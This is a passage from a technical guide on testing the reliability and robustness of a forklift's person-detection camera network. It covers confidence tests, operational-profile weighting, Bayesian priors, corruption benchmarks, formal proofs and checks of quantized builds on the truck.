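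The team can keep the 95% confidence level however many slices there are, because a camera that exceeds the limit in one slice still has to pass that slice's test. But a good camera that misses 1 in 10,000 encounters in every slice has only a 3% chance of passing all 12 zero-miss tests. If the team allows three misses per slice, the chance rises to about 91%, and the 12 tests together take 93,000 encounters and 3,100 hours.

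A looser limit for rare slices requires far fewer tests, since 299 encounters without a miss are enough to support a miss rate of 1 in 100. But it also gives crouching workers less protection than everyone else. The people who set the tolerable risk should decide whether to accept that, not a test engineer working alone on a tight schedule.

### Weighting by the operational profile

Estimating how many people the fleet will miss in a year requires both the slice results and an operational profile, which lists how often each condition occurs in use. In this invented example, each encounter belongs to exactly one row.

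| Condition | Misses per 1,000 encounters | Share of encounters, site A | Share of encounters, site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light, clean lens | 0.2 | 90% | 80% |
| Dim light | 2 | 8% | 8% |
| Dusty lens | 10 | 1.5% | 2% |
| Just out of the cold store | 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Weighted average | – | 0.59 | 2.52 |

The same camera is within the limit on average at site A and well over it at site B, but it fails the slice requirement at both. A test with equal numbers of encounters in each row would give about 8 misses per 1,000, which is wrong for both sites. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

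Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, adapted this weighting to neural networks that classify inputs. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i, they estimate the probability Op_i that an input in use falls into it, and they estimate the network's error rate λ_i by testing it on random inputs from the cell. The probability that the network misclassifies the next input is then λ = Σ Op_i λ_i.

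On a simple set of points in a square, divided into 62,500 cells, Zhao and colleagues' estimate was 0.49%, compared with an error rate of 1.8% on the ordinary test set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was 23.4%, compared with 8.5% on the test set. The error rate on an ordinary test set can therefore be higher or lower than this kind of estimate. CIFAR-10 had far too many cells to examine, so the researchers compressed the images and checked only the 23,000 most frequent cells, which took almost seven seconds each. They gave no confidence limit for the CIFAR-10 estimate.

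The method depends on six assumptions:

- Estimates for different cells are independent.
- Inputs with different correct labels lie at least a certain distance apart, and the available data are enough to estimate that distance.
- The data follow the operational profile.
- All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same correct label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
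- Inputs within a cell are equally likely.

The fifth assumption is the most worrying for the forklift. Many cells contain no labelled data, and in those cells the method takes the network's majority answer as the correct label. If the network consistently overlooked workers behind foil in such a cell, the method would label the cell "no person" and count no errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and suggest that people label such cells once there is a way to detect them.

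*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method by drawing a random sample of cells. This adds a seventh assumption, that sampling the cells causes most of the uncertainty. The paper tries the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. For the forklift, the method could help developers find weak spots, but it can't replace a test of whole encounters because it estimates errors per picture.

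### Where testing runs out

Under the zero-failure rule, it takes about 3 million failure-free hours to support a dangerous-failure rate below one in a million per hour. The whole fleet would need 7.5 years to collect those hours, and every truck would have to run the same build throughout. The company's limit of 0.04 collisions a year equals one in 10 million hours, which is ten times stricter and would take 75 years to support.

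In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated the testing time needed for systems such as flight controls. If a system may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure has to be about 10^10 hours. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

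Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

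Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how well a failure-free run predicts future reliability for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t + t₀). After one failure-free year, a fleet therefore has a 50% chance of another and a 9% chance of ten more. A good track record with earlier products adds little confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes.

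These arguments concern very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli class anything above one failure in 1,000 hours as "low reliability". The camera's permitted 0.005 misses an hour falls in that class, and ordinary tests can check it. The forklift fleet's collision rate needs evidence other than ordinary tests. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should quantify software reliability when they can, though it won't always be practical.

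### Prior evidence

What the team knew before the test can help support a claim about the failure rate. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. Few people could justify a complete prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the approach now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

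Suppose tests of a similar camera make the team 75% confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts this 75% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 25% just above 1 in 1,000. After n encounters without a miss, the confidence that the camera meets its limit is

0.75 × 0.9999^n / (0.75 × 0.9999^n + 0.25 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% after 2,050 encounters. With 90% confidence at the start, 830 would be enough, but with 50% the team would need 3,270, more than under the zero-failure rule. (The comparison is loose, because this 95% is a degree of belief about the particular camera.)

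In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue that prior knowledge offers substantial advantages when the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road tests begin. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software engineers could often justify such expectations. In their example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but tests for only 1,000 hours, has to believe almost from the start that the software will reach a million.

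Doubts about whether test results are independent make a limit on failure probability even harder to support. Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the assessor also suspects that successive results are positively correlated, a long run of successes first raises confidence and eventually lowers it, because the tests may all be too easy or the test equipment may not be recording failures. A few isolated failures can then allow confidence to keep growing, because they are evidence that the results are not perfectly correlated. The forklift team can partly address this doubt with little effort by covering the lens in some encounters and checking that the equipment records the misses.

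Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the least favourable prior changes with the claim, the statistical model and the results. A team therefore can't assume that a prior that is conservative for one requirement will be conservative for another.

### Simulation and redundancy

Simulation produces trials much faster than a test track. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that by 2020 the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. The forklift's 3 million hours contain 15 million encounters of 13 frames each, which one computer could replay at normal speed in about 226 days.

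The team could also simulate hard encounters more often than they occur and weight the results to correct for this. If hard encounters make up 1% of real use but half of the simulation, each one gets a weight of 0.02. For very rare errors, Dong and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. For example, six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, lead to an event with a probability of 1 in a million.

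The team still needs 15 million realistic encounters. If simulated foil reflects light differently from real foil, running more simulated hours makes the result more precise but doesn't correct it. The team therefore has to compare simulated and staged results for the same scenes, and the number of staged encounters limits how closely it can check that they agree.

Multiplying the miss rates of two redundant detectors can replace testing them together only if their misses are independent. If each detector misses 1 encounter in 1,000, both would then miss 1 in a million. But suppose all the misses occur in the hardest 1% of encounters, where each detector independently misses 1 in 10. Each still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, but both miss 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often.

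Experiments on conventional software found the same kind of dependence. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers have to measure joint failures directly, which brings back the original problem of testing for very rare failures.

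The forklift's laser scanner works on a different principle from the camera, so the two should share fewer weaknesses than two networks trained on the same pictures. The risk table allows the scanner to fail in 1 of 10 cases that the camera and driver have both missed. Twenty-nine successful stops in a row would be enough to support that figure, but they all have to come from cases the other two have missed. Switching off the camera would provide 29 trials in an hour, but mostly in easy scenes where the camera would have worked.

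### Reused tests and moved thresholds

Staging thousands of encounters for every build is expensive, so teams record them and replay the recordings. Suppose a network misses four of 2,995 recorded encounters, and the developers retrain it until it catches all four. A clean replay then shows that the network handles those four, but not that it would miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 new ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can give confidence that it hasn't. Under the zero-failure rule, the count of failure-free encounters therefore restarts at zero after a fix.

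Choosing the best of many builds also weakens the evidence. If 20 builds each miss exactly 1 encounter in 1,000, and their misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Related builds tend to miss the same people, so the real figure is probably lower, but it can still be well above 5%. A team can avoid this by giving developers one set of recordings and using a second set, which the developers never see, to make the final decision on a single build.

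Extending a test after a bad result is a subtler mistake. Suppose a team plans for 2,995 encounters, sees one miss and extends the test to 4,740, where the table allows one miss. Either test alone would pass a camera with a miss rate exactly at the limit 5% of the time, but this combination would pass it 7.6% of the time. A team that wants the option of extending has to plan for it in advance and use slightly longer tests.

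Changing the limit after seeing the test results is a new decision about risk, and the new limit needs a new test. Four misses in 2,995 encounters support a limit of about 3 in 1,000, and somebody may suggest that this was always good enough. Adopting it would triple the expected collisions in the risk table, from 0.04 to 0.12 a year. Management may accept that increase, but it should record the decision.

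Companies are starting to sell this kind of evidence. In October 2026, the German testing company TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with QuantPi, which makes a platform for testing AI systems. They claim that the platform gives "statistical guarantees and defined confidence limits" without access to a model's parameters or training data, and that manufacturers can use the results in conformity assessment. QuantPi's chief executive said that a notified body for machinery, an organisation authorised to assess products under EU law, had formally recognised the company's evidence. Testing without access to the model can work in principle, since the zero-failure rule doesn't require it either. But the announcement comes from the partners themselves and includes no sample sizes or test results. A forklift maker would still need to ask how many independent encounters a confidence limit is based on,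 and whose operational profile they follow.

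## Testing robustness when conditions change

If the forklift team stages all 2,995 encounters on dry days with a clean lens, the result doesn't show how well the camera works with a muddy lens in November. To test robustness, the team has to change the conditions deliberately and measure how much the camera's performance drops.

Official documents rarely explain how to test robustness when conditions change. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), hosted by the European Defence Agency, uses the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of robustness, which covers "any circumstances". It suggests measuring delays, errors and deviations, as well as introducing errors and simulating attacks. It doesn't specify how large the introduced errors should be or set a pass mark, so the team has to work out both.

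### From the scene to the network

The team can find plausible changes by tracing how light from the warehouse becomes the network's input and listing what could go wrong at each step.

| Point on the path | Plausible changes | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | dim aisle, low sun at the loading door, dust in the air | lux where the person stands, visibility in metres |
| Lens | dirt, condensation after the cold store, scratches | share of the lens covered, minutes until it clears |
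| Sensor | noise, overexposure, motion blur | exposure time, signal gain, blur in pixels |
| Mounting | a knock that tilts the camera, a raised load in view | degrees of tilt, share of the picture blocked |
| Image preparation | stronger compression, lost data, different resizing | compression setting, share of data lost |

The severities should come from measurements on real trucks. Suppose the camera spreads 640 pixels over 80 degrees, or 8 pixels per degree, and the truck turns at 45 degrees a second. With an exposure of 2 ms in good light, the picture smears by 0.7 pixels. In a dim aisle, the exposure might rise to 20 ms and the smear to 7 pixels. A person 8 metres away is about 29 pixels wide, so the smear is a quarter of the person's width. The team could test smears of 1, 4 and 7 pixels, which its trucks produce, and then 14 pixels to see how the network behaves beyond that range.

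Some changes make the labels wrong. If simulated mud covers a person completely, no network could find that person, so the team should remove the label when it compares networks. Because the person is still in the aisle, the team also has to report how many people each change hid and assign their protection to another safeguard, such as the laser scanner or a rule about cleaning the lens.

The team then tests every slice at every severity, using the same recorded encounters with and without the change, because otherwise a difference in the results could come from different people or a different aisle. Recordings are good for finding weak spots, but the final claim must be tested on fresh encounters. The earlier requirement for dust on 30% of the lens allows 5 misses in 1,000. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that the system meets it takes 598 fresh encounters with real dust and no misses.

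For each slice, the report should give the absolute error and the relative loss, which is the percentage increase in error over normal conditions. It should also identify the worst slice, because an average can hide it.

### One network at two sites

The results for each slice need to be weighted by operational profile, as before. In this invented example, the team's development target is at most 1% missed frames on average.

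| Condition | Frames missed | Relative loss | Share of frames, first site | Share of frames, second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light, clean lens | 0.5% | – | 85% | 50% |
| Low light | 2% | 300% | 10% | 30% |
| Dirty lens | 6% | 1,100% | 5% | 20% |
| Weighted average | – | – | 0.925% | 2.05% |

The network fails at the second site and passes only narrowly at the first. A week of careless lens cleaning at the first site could raise the share of frames with a dirty lens from 5% to 6.4%. If those extra frames replace normal ones, the average reaches 1%.

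A supplier that publishes only "0.925%" gives the second site no way to predict its own result. It also leaves out that the network misses 6% of frames when the lens is dirty, which matters more than either average to the person in front of the truck.

### Mean corruption error

Researchers often summarise robustness to many changes in one number. The best-known method comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the ImageNet-C dataset. ImageNet-C contains the validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, altered by 15 simulated corruptions at five levels of severity each. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression.

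Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compared every network with AlexNet, an early image classifier. If E(s,c) is a network's error rate at severity s of corruption c, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s,c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s,c)

with both sums running over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

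A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on undamaged pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error first:

Relative CE(c) = Σ (E(s,c) − E_clean) / Σ (E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet,clean)

Mean corruption error (mCE) and its relative version can give conflicting results. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, had a lower clean error (23.9% against 43.5%) and an mCE of 76.7, but by the relative measure robustness had declined from AlexNet to ResNet. Clean accuracy can also be a misleading guide to robustness when choosing between two networks. VGG-19 made fewer errors than ResNet-18 on clean images (27.6% against 30.2%) but had a worse mCE (88.9 against 84.7).

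Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how often a network's answer changes between nearly identical consecutive video frames. A single detection triggers the forklift's brake, so flickering answers would be more likely to cause unnecessary slow-downs than to make the system miss a person.

mCE is useful for ranking networks but poor as a requirement, because dividing by AlexNet's errors removes any link to the number of people missed. The details also vary between laboratories. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different processing for ImageNet-C, and reports the plain average error alongside mCE.

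### CrowdCC, a test of corruption and quantization together

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) applied these ideas to crowd counting, in which a network estimates how many people are in a picture. They tested 26 networks on 2,432 pictures from four datasets, with 23 simulated corruptions at three severities. They ran each network at FP32, 16-bit floating point (FP16) and INT8.

Their calibration is a good model for the forklift team. Where a camera or video setting controls the damage, they varied that setting. Low light, for example, means 60%, 40% or 20% of the original exposure. They scaled blur to the usual distance between heads, because the same blur does more harm when people look small. The strongest motion blur is a quarter of that distance, typically 4.3 pixels in the ShanghaiTech A dataset and 8.3 in ShanghaiTech B. For rain and snow, they kept selected measures, such as contrast,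 within the middle 80% of values found in real bad-weather photographs. They also checked in sample pictures that the labelled heads were still visible.

Seven of the corruptions hide heads or push them out of the picture. For these, Hasan and Peng removed the labels for the affected heads, a median of 9.4% of heads, and divided the error by the fraction of labels that remained.

The error in CrowdCC is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the estimated and true counts. Relative degradation (RD) compares the average over all corruptions and severities with the clean error:

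RD = 100 × (corrupted MAE − clean MAE) / clean MAE

These are the five most damaging corruptions and the mildest one, with the average increase in error at FP32.

| Corruption | Average of the four datasets | ShanghaiTech A | ShanghaiTech B | UCF-QNRF | JHU-Crowd++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-field defocus (distant people out of focus) | 98.75% | 22% | 320% | 29% | 24% |
| Highlight clipping (overexposure) | 86.21% | 40% | 227% | 49% | 30% |
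| Haze | 84.46% | 39% | 252% | 28% | 18% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.52% | 49% | 183% | 35% | 58% |
| Lens flare | 66.28% | 23% | 206% | 26% | 10% |
| Cast shadow | 11.50% | 8% | 29% | 6% | 3% |

ShanghaiTech B largely determines this ranking. The networks' median clean error there is only about 8 people, compared with 63 on ShanghaiTech A, so even a small increase is large in percentage terms. On the other three datasets, defocus raises error by an average of only 25%, and Gaussian noise is the worst corruption at 47%.

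A report needs to give both the absolute and the relative increase in error, because similar absolute increases can be very different in relative terms. Under defocus, CSRNet's error rises from 11.4 to 50.2 people on ShanghaiTech B, an increase of 39 people, or 340%. On UCF-QNRF, it rises from 95.8 to 126.1, an increase of 30 people, or 32%.

The ranking also depends on the chosen severities, since a "high" shadow isn't necessarily as strong as a "high" blur. And it applies to crowds, where dirt and droplets on the lens raised the error by only about 14% on average, partly because a droplet hides a few heads among hundreds. On a forklift's camera, a droplet might hide the only person in view. In the four networks that also locate people, corruption made them miss real people more often than it made them report people who weren't there, and this result probably carries over better to other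 settings.

Accuracy on clean images was an imperfect guide to accuracy on corrupted ones. On three of the four datasets, the network with the lowest error on clean images did not have the lowest error on corrupted images, although the gap was sometimes tiny. On JHU-Crowd++, the best network on clean images had an error of 64.0 on corrupted images, and the lowest was 63.8. On all four datasets, the network with the highest error on clean images also had the highest error on corrupted images. Clean tests can therefore eliminate poor networks, but a team choosing among good ones has to test them on corrupted images.

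Relative degradation alone would have been a worse guide. On ShanghaiTech A, corruption raised the error of the network ZIP-Small by only 8.8%, the smallest increase of any network. But its error on clean images was already high, so its error on corrupted images was 77.8 people, well above the 68.9 of STEERER-HRNet, whose error rose by 26.6%.

Switching from FP32 to FP16 changed relative degradation by a median of only 0.04 percentage points, while switching to INT8 changed it by 1.91 points. With INT8, relative degradation fell in 60 of 104 comparisons and rose in 44, a split that chance could explain. Some of the decreases did not reflect better robustness. On JHU-Crowd++, INT8 lowered ZIP-Pico's relative degradation from 11.9% to 4.8% only because the clean error rose more than the corrupted error. The clean error rose from 76.0 to 91.4, and the corrupted error from 85.0 to 95.8.

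Hasan and Peng measured speed and energy on a Jetson Orin NX. INT8 was slower than FP16 in 17 of 104 cases, and in 13 of those it also used more energy. At INT8, the smallest network, MCNN, ran at 0.72 times its FP16 speed, while CLIP-EBC-RN50 ran at 2.26 times its FP16 speed. Slow INT8 versions tended to have more steps that convert data between formats, although Hasan and Peng do not claim that this is the cause. STEERER-HRNet processed 4.2 images a second on ShanghaiTech B at FP32, 8.9 at FP16 and about 10 at INT8. It might therefore need INT8 to keep up with a camera that delivers 10 frames a second.

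CrowdCC measures all its accuracy figures on an A100, a graphics processor for data centres, and compiles the networks separately for the Jetson, so it doesn't show how accurate any Jetson build is on damaged pictures. It also applies only one corruption at a time, whereas a dim aisle causes both noise and motion blur.

### When simulated damage predicts real damage

All the corruptions in CrowdCC are simulated, and Hasan and Peng warn that their rankings may not carry over to real bad weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated corruptions are a good guide to real ones for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, first on pictures with 15 simulated corruptions and then on ACDC, a collection of real street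 photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

The average score over all simulated corruptions correlated at 0.759 with the score on the real photographs, where 1 is a perfect match. The results for single conditions varied much more.

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

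Performance on simulated snow predicted performance on real snow well, although the two look different to people. Simulated fog predicted performance on real fog poorly, and simulated frost predicted it better. A realistic appearance is therefore not enough to validate a simulation. The weak result for night is less surprising, since changing an image's overall brightness doesn't add headlights, glare or noise.

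Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. (*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reaches the same conclusion but repeats their analysis, so it isn't independent support.) Relying on that proxy is reasonable for a first selection among many networks, but too lenient for a safety requirement that names fog or darkness. Their worst-case score, a network's lowest result under any of the simulated corruptions, correlated slightly better with real conditions than the average did, which is another reason to report the worst slice.

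Even a high correlation only helps to rank networks. If every network missed twice as many people in real snow as in simulated snow, the correlation could still be perfect, but a network that just met its miss-rate limit in simulation would have twice the allowed rate in real snow. The forklift team's comparison of simulated and staged encounters should therefore include dust. If the miss rates agree, the team can use simulation to test dust severities between the staged ones.

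Other benchmarks use changes that arose naturally. WILDS, an influential early collection, was released around 2020 by a Stanford-led team. It includes tumour images from hospitals and animal photographs from automatic cameras that supplied none of the training data. Such tests capture everything that differs between two sites at once, including differences nobody thought to simulate, but a poor result doesn't show which difference caused it.

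*Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of almost 6 million photographs for person detectors small enough to run on microcontrollers. The researchers sorted parts of the test set by distance, lighting and other features, and compared networks trained on Wake Vision with identical networks trained on an older dataset, Visual Wake Words. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of people found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

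| Slice | Trained on Wake Vision | Trained on Visual Wake Words |
|---|---|---|
| Dark pictures | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Bright pictures | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pictures of people, such as posters | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| People far away | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The newer training data improved detection overall and in the dark but worsened it at a distance, which an overall accuracy score would not have revealed. Banbury and colleagues trace the loss to a filter that by default excludes people who take up less than 5% of the picture, compared with 0.5% in the older dataset. With the forklift's camera, a standing adult takes up about 0.9% of the picture at 8 metres and 3.6% at 4 metres. The network has to detect people between those two distances, so this default would exclude the people who matter most.

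Wake Vision's slices only roughly represent the operating domain. The dataset classifies pictures as "dark" by their average pixel value, so a picture of a worker in shadow beside a bright loading door could count as normally lit. About 2.2% of the test labels are wrong, compared with 7.8% in Visual Wake Words. That is still 22 times the forklift's limit of 1 in 1,000, so the dataset couldn't verify such a limit even with unlimited pictures.

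The same procedure works for other sensors. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech researchers have long concentrated on street noise, chatter and wind, and they cite collections of noisy test recordings from as early as 2000. In a heart monitor, the signal travels from the skin through the electrode and amplifier to the network, and plausible changes include sweat, arm movement and a loose electrode. The labels also need checking, because if the electrode falls off, the correct answer changes from "normal rhythm" to "no usable signal". For a motion sensor, the change may be simpler, such as the user wearing it on the other wrist.

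### What a formal proof guarantees

Tests can only try a sample of changed inputs, while a formal robustness proof covers every change within a stated bound. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, deals with formal methods for neural networks.

A verification tool can sometimes prove that a network will still detect a worker in a picture if each colour value changes by up to 2 steps on its scale from 0 to 255. A picture of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 colour values, so nobody could try every combination. Instead, the tool calculates a range for each value inside the network that is certain to contain every possible result. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.55 and 0.65 and b between 0.35 and 0.45, its result must lie between 0.65 and 0.95. The tool carries these ranges through the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "person" stays above the detection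 threshold, the tool has proved that no change within the 2-step limit can make the network miss this worker.

The ranges usually become too wide during the calculation, because the tool may combine extremes that can't occur in the same picture. It can then keep splitting the problem into smaller cases and calculating tighter ranges for each, until it finds a proof, finds a changed picture that breaks the rule, or runs out of time.

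*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how seven tools performed this task on standard problems. The time limits for the problems in each set could add up to at most six hours, and the tools ran on cloud machines with up to 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Because a false proof is much worse than no proof, a wrong answer lost 150 points, while a correct one earned 10.

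Whether these methods are feasible depends on both the size of the network and how much of its input may vary. The competition's problems included ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But a proof that lets a few pixels vary is far easier than one that lets all of them vary. NNV's developers also offer a method that handles larger networks and inputs better than their verification tool does, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

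A successful proof applies only to one picture and one bound. Fog falls outside a small bound because it changes many pixels by large amounts. If light haze lets through 80% of the light from an object and adds a grey veil, a dark pixel might brighten from 0.20 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 31 steps out of 255, or 15 times the bound in the example. Widening the bound to include fog would also admit pictures in which the worker has disappeared, so the proof would fail. A tool could instead analyse a mathematical model of fog with varying density, but the proof would then cover only that model.

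A proof about pictures from one warehouse doesn't extend to pictures from a new one. It also doesn't show that the network's answers are correct. If the network overlooks a crouching worker, the tool could prove that it overlooks the worker under every allowed change. The proof covers only the network file that the tool analysed, so rounding in an INT8 build or a fault in the program that merges the boxes could still cause a miss.

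These limits make formal proofs a poor fit for the forklift's camera. Proofs suit small networks with a few physical inputs much better, such as one that sets brake pressure from speed, load and slope. For such a network, the bounds can match the sensors' known measurement errors, and the tool may be able to cover the whole operating domain.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker looks for the change that does the most harm, even if it would rarely occur by accident. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average performance over a set of common changes and adversarial robustness as performance under the worst small change. A low miss rate in dust therefore doesn't show that the camera would resist a pattern designed to fool it.

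For the forklift, an attack on individual pixels is fairly implausible, because someone with access to the camera's data could disconnect the camera instead. A printed pattern on a jacket or a pallet is easier to arrange. The team should treat this as a security threat with its own test, in which specialists who know the network try to stop it from detecting a person. Passing once is weak evidence of robustness because, as Hendrycks and Dietterich note, new defences have often quickly failed against new attacks.

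### What training can improve

Training the network on pictures similar to those in a weak slice may bring only a narrow benefit. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite studies in which training on one type of blur didn't help enough with other types, and training on several types slightly reduced performance. They also discourage training on the corruptions used in the test, because the score would no longer show how the network handles unfamiliar ones. The forklift team could train with simulated dust and noise but keep other changes, such as condensation, for testing only.

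Better labels help small networks in particular. When Banbury and colleagues raised the share of wrong training labels from 6.8% to 15%, their smallest network lost 1.3% in accuracy and their largest lost 0.5%. Training first on a large set with many errors and then on a smaller, cleaner one gave the best accuracy, 85.7%, compared with 84.9% for the clean set alone and 80.8% for the large set alone. But relabelling about 70,000 validation and test images cost $7,000, and they estimate that 6 million would cost about $600,000.

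Computer-generated pictures are cheaper and could show crouching workers without putting anyone in front of a truck. But *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that networks trained on synthetic images were much less robust to common corruptions. A ResNet-50 trained on real photographs correctly classified 80% of clean pictures and 48% of motion-blurred ones, compared with 43% and 6% for a version trained on synthetic images. This is probably because real photographs already contain some noise and blur, while generated ones are too clean. A team that uses generated pictures should therefore add realistic camera flaws to them and mix the pictures with real footage.

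Changing the training objective can also improve robustness. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, networks trained with the paper's method to classify CIFAR-10 photographs were substantially more resistant to attacks than networks trained the ordinary way. Many of them also outperformed a network trained specifically against such an attack.

These remedies take effort during development but needn't slow the network down on the truck. A larger network might also be more robust, but it would use more of the 100 ms. After any remedy, the team has to rerun the tests on every slice, because performance can improve in the dark but fall at 8 metres, as it did in Wake Vision. For a dirty lens, a wiper or a stricter cleaning rule may achieve more for the effort than further training. A clean lens also helps the network detect people whom mud would hide completely, which training can't do.

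## Checking the compressed model on the real device

Developers usually train a network in FP32 on a workstation and run most of their robustness tests there. The forklift runs an INT8 version of that network, compiled for the truck's chip and fed by its camera software. Results from the workstation apply to the truck only as far as the two versions produce the same outputs. Several steps between training and installation can change those outputs.

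### What changes on the way to the truck

The INT8 build rounds and clips both the weights and the values that pass between layers. Suppose the conversion tool runs 500 sample pictures through the network and finds that the values in one layer never exceed 6.35. To fit them into 127 steps, the tool sets the step size to 6.35 / 127 = 0.05. On the truck, a value of 2.37 then equals 47.4 steps, which rounds to 47 steps, or 2.35. If the next layer multiplies this by a weight of 0.42, the error is about 0.008, which hardly matters.

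But low sun through a loading door might produce a value of 9.20, higher than in any sample picture. This would take 184 steps, so the software clips it to 127, or 6.35, and its contribution to the next layer falls from 3.86 to 2.67. Assume for simplicity that this contribution goes straight into the raw score x for "person", and that the software converts raw scores with the common formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Clipping would then lower a raw score of 0.50 to −0.70, and the final score from 0.62 to 0.33. If the threshold is 0.5, the truck no longer detects the person.

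The sample pictures therefore have to cover the difficult slices. Extending the range to 12.70 as a precaution doubles the step size and the largest rounding error.

Many teams also prune the network, setting its least important weights to zero. The chip may then lack an operation that the network uses, so the runtime runs that operation on another processor, replaces it or fails. *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025) describes a phone accelerator that could not convert between number formats, so the main processor had to do it. *ExecuTorch* (2026), a paper on a runtime for phones and other devices, reports that many models crashed under another runtime, LiteRT, with graphics acceleration switched on. A replacement operation may give slightly different results, which are harder to notice than a crash.

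Some of the largest differences arise before the picture reaches the network. For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues photographed a screen with five phones and ran the same image classifier on the photos. Accuracy was similar for all five phones, between 59% and 64%. Yet for 14–17% of the images, the classifier was right on at least one phone's photo and wrong on another's.

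They then looked for the cause:

- Processing the same raw photos with two different programs produced such conflicts in 14.1% of cases.
- Saving them in four different file formats produced conflicts in 9.7%.
- Running identical files on five phones produced conflicts in only 0.64%, because two phones decoded JPEG files differently from the rest. With PNG files, there were no conflicts at all.

The processors made no measurable difference in that experiment. More recently, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Mobile AI Factory*, after copying small language models for ten tasks from a server to a OnePlus 15 phone. On the phone's main processor, the scores for eight tasks changed by at most 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest change across all ten was 0.016. However, these overall scores can hide changes in individual answers.

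The forklift camera's exposure, colour and compression settings are therefore part of the build. If the supplier updates the camera's firmware, the company has a new build even though the network file is the same.

### Comparing two builds stage by stage

The team starts by freezing a reference set of several thousand raw camera frames from every slice, together with the workstation build's output at each stage. The set should include many frames with scores near the threshold, because their results change most easily. Cidon and colleagues found that the network had low confidence on most of the pictures that received conflicting answers.

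The truck then processes the same raw frames, and the team compares the two builds at each stage. The limits here are invented.

| Stage | What to compare | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared picture | each colour value, from 0 to 255 | differs by at most 1 |
| Network output | score for "person" | differs by at most 0.05 in 99.9% of frames |
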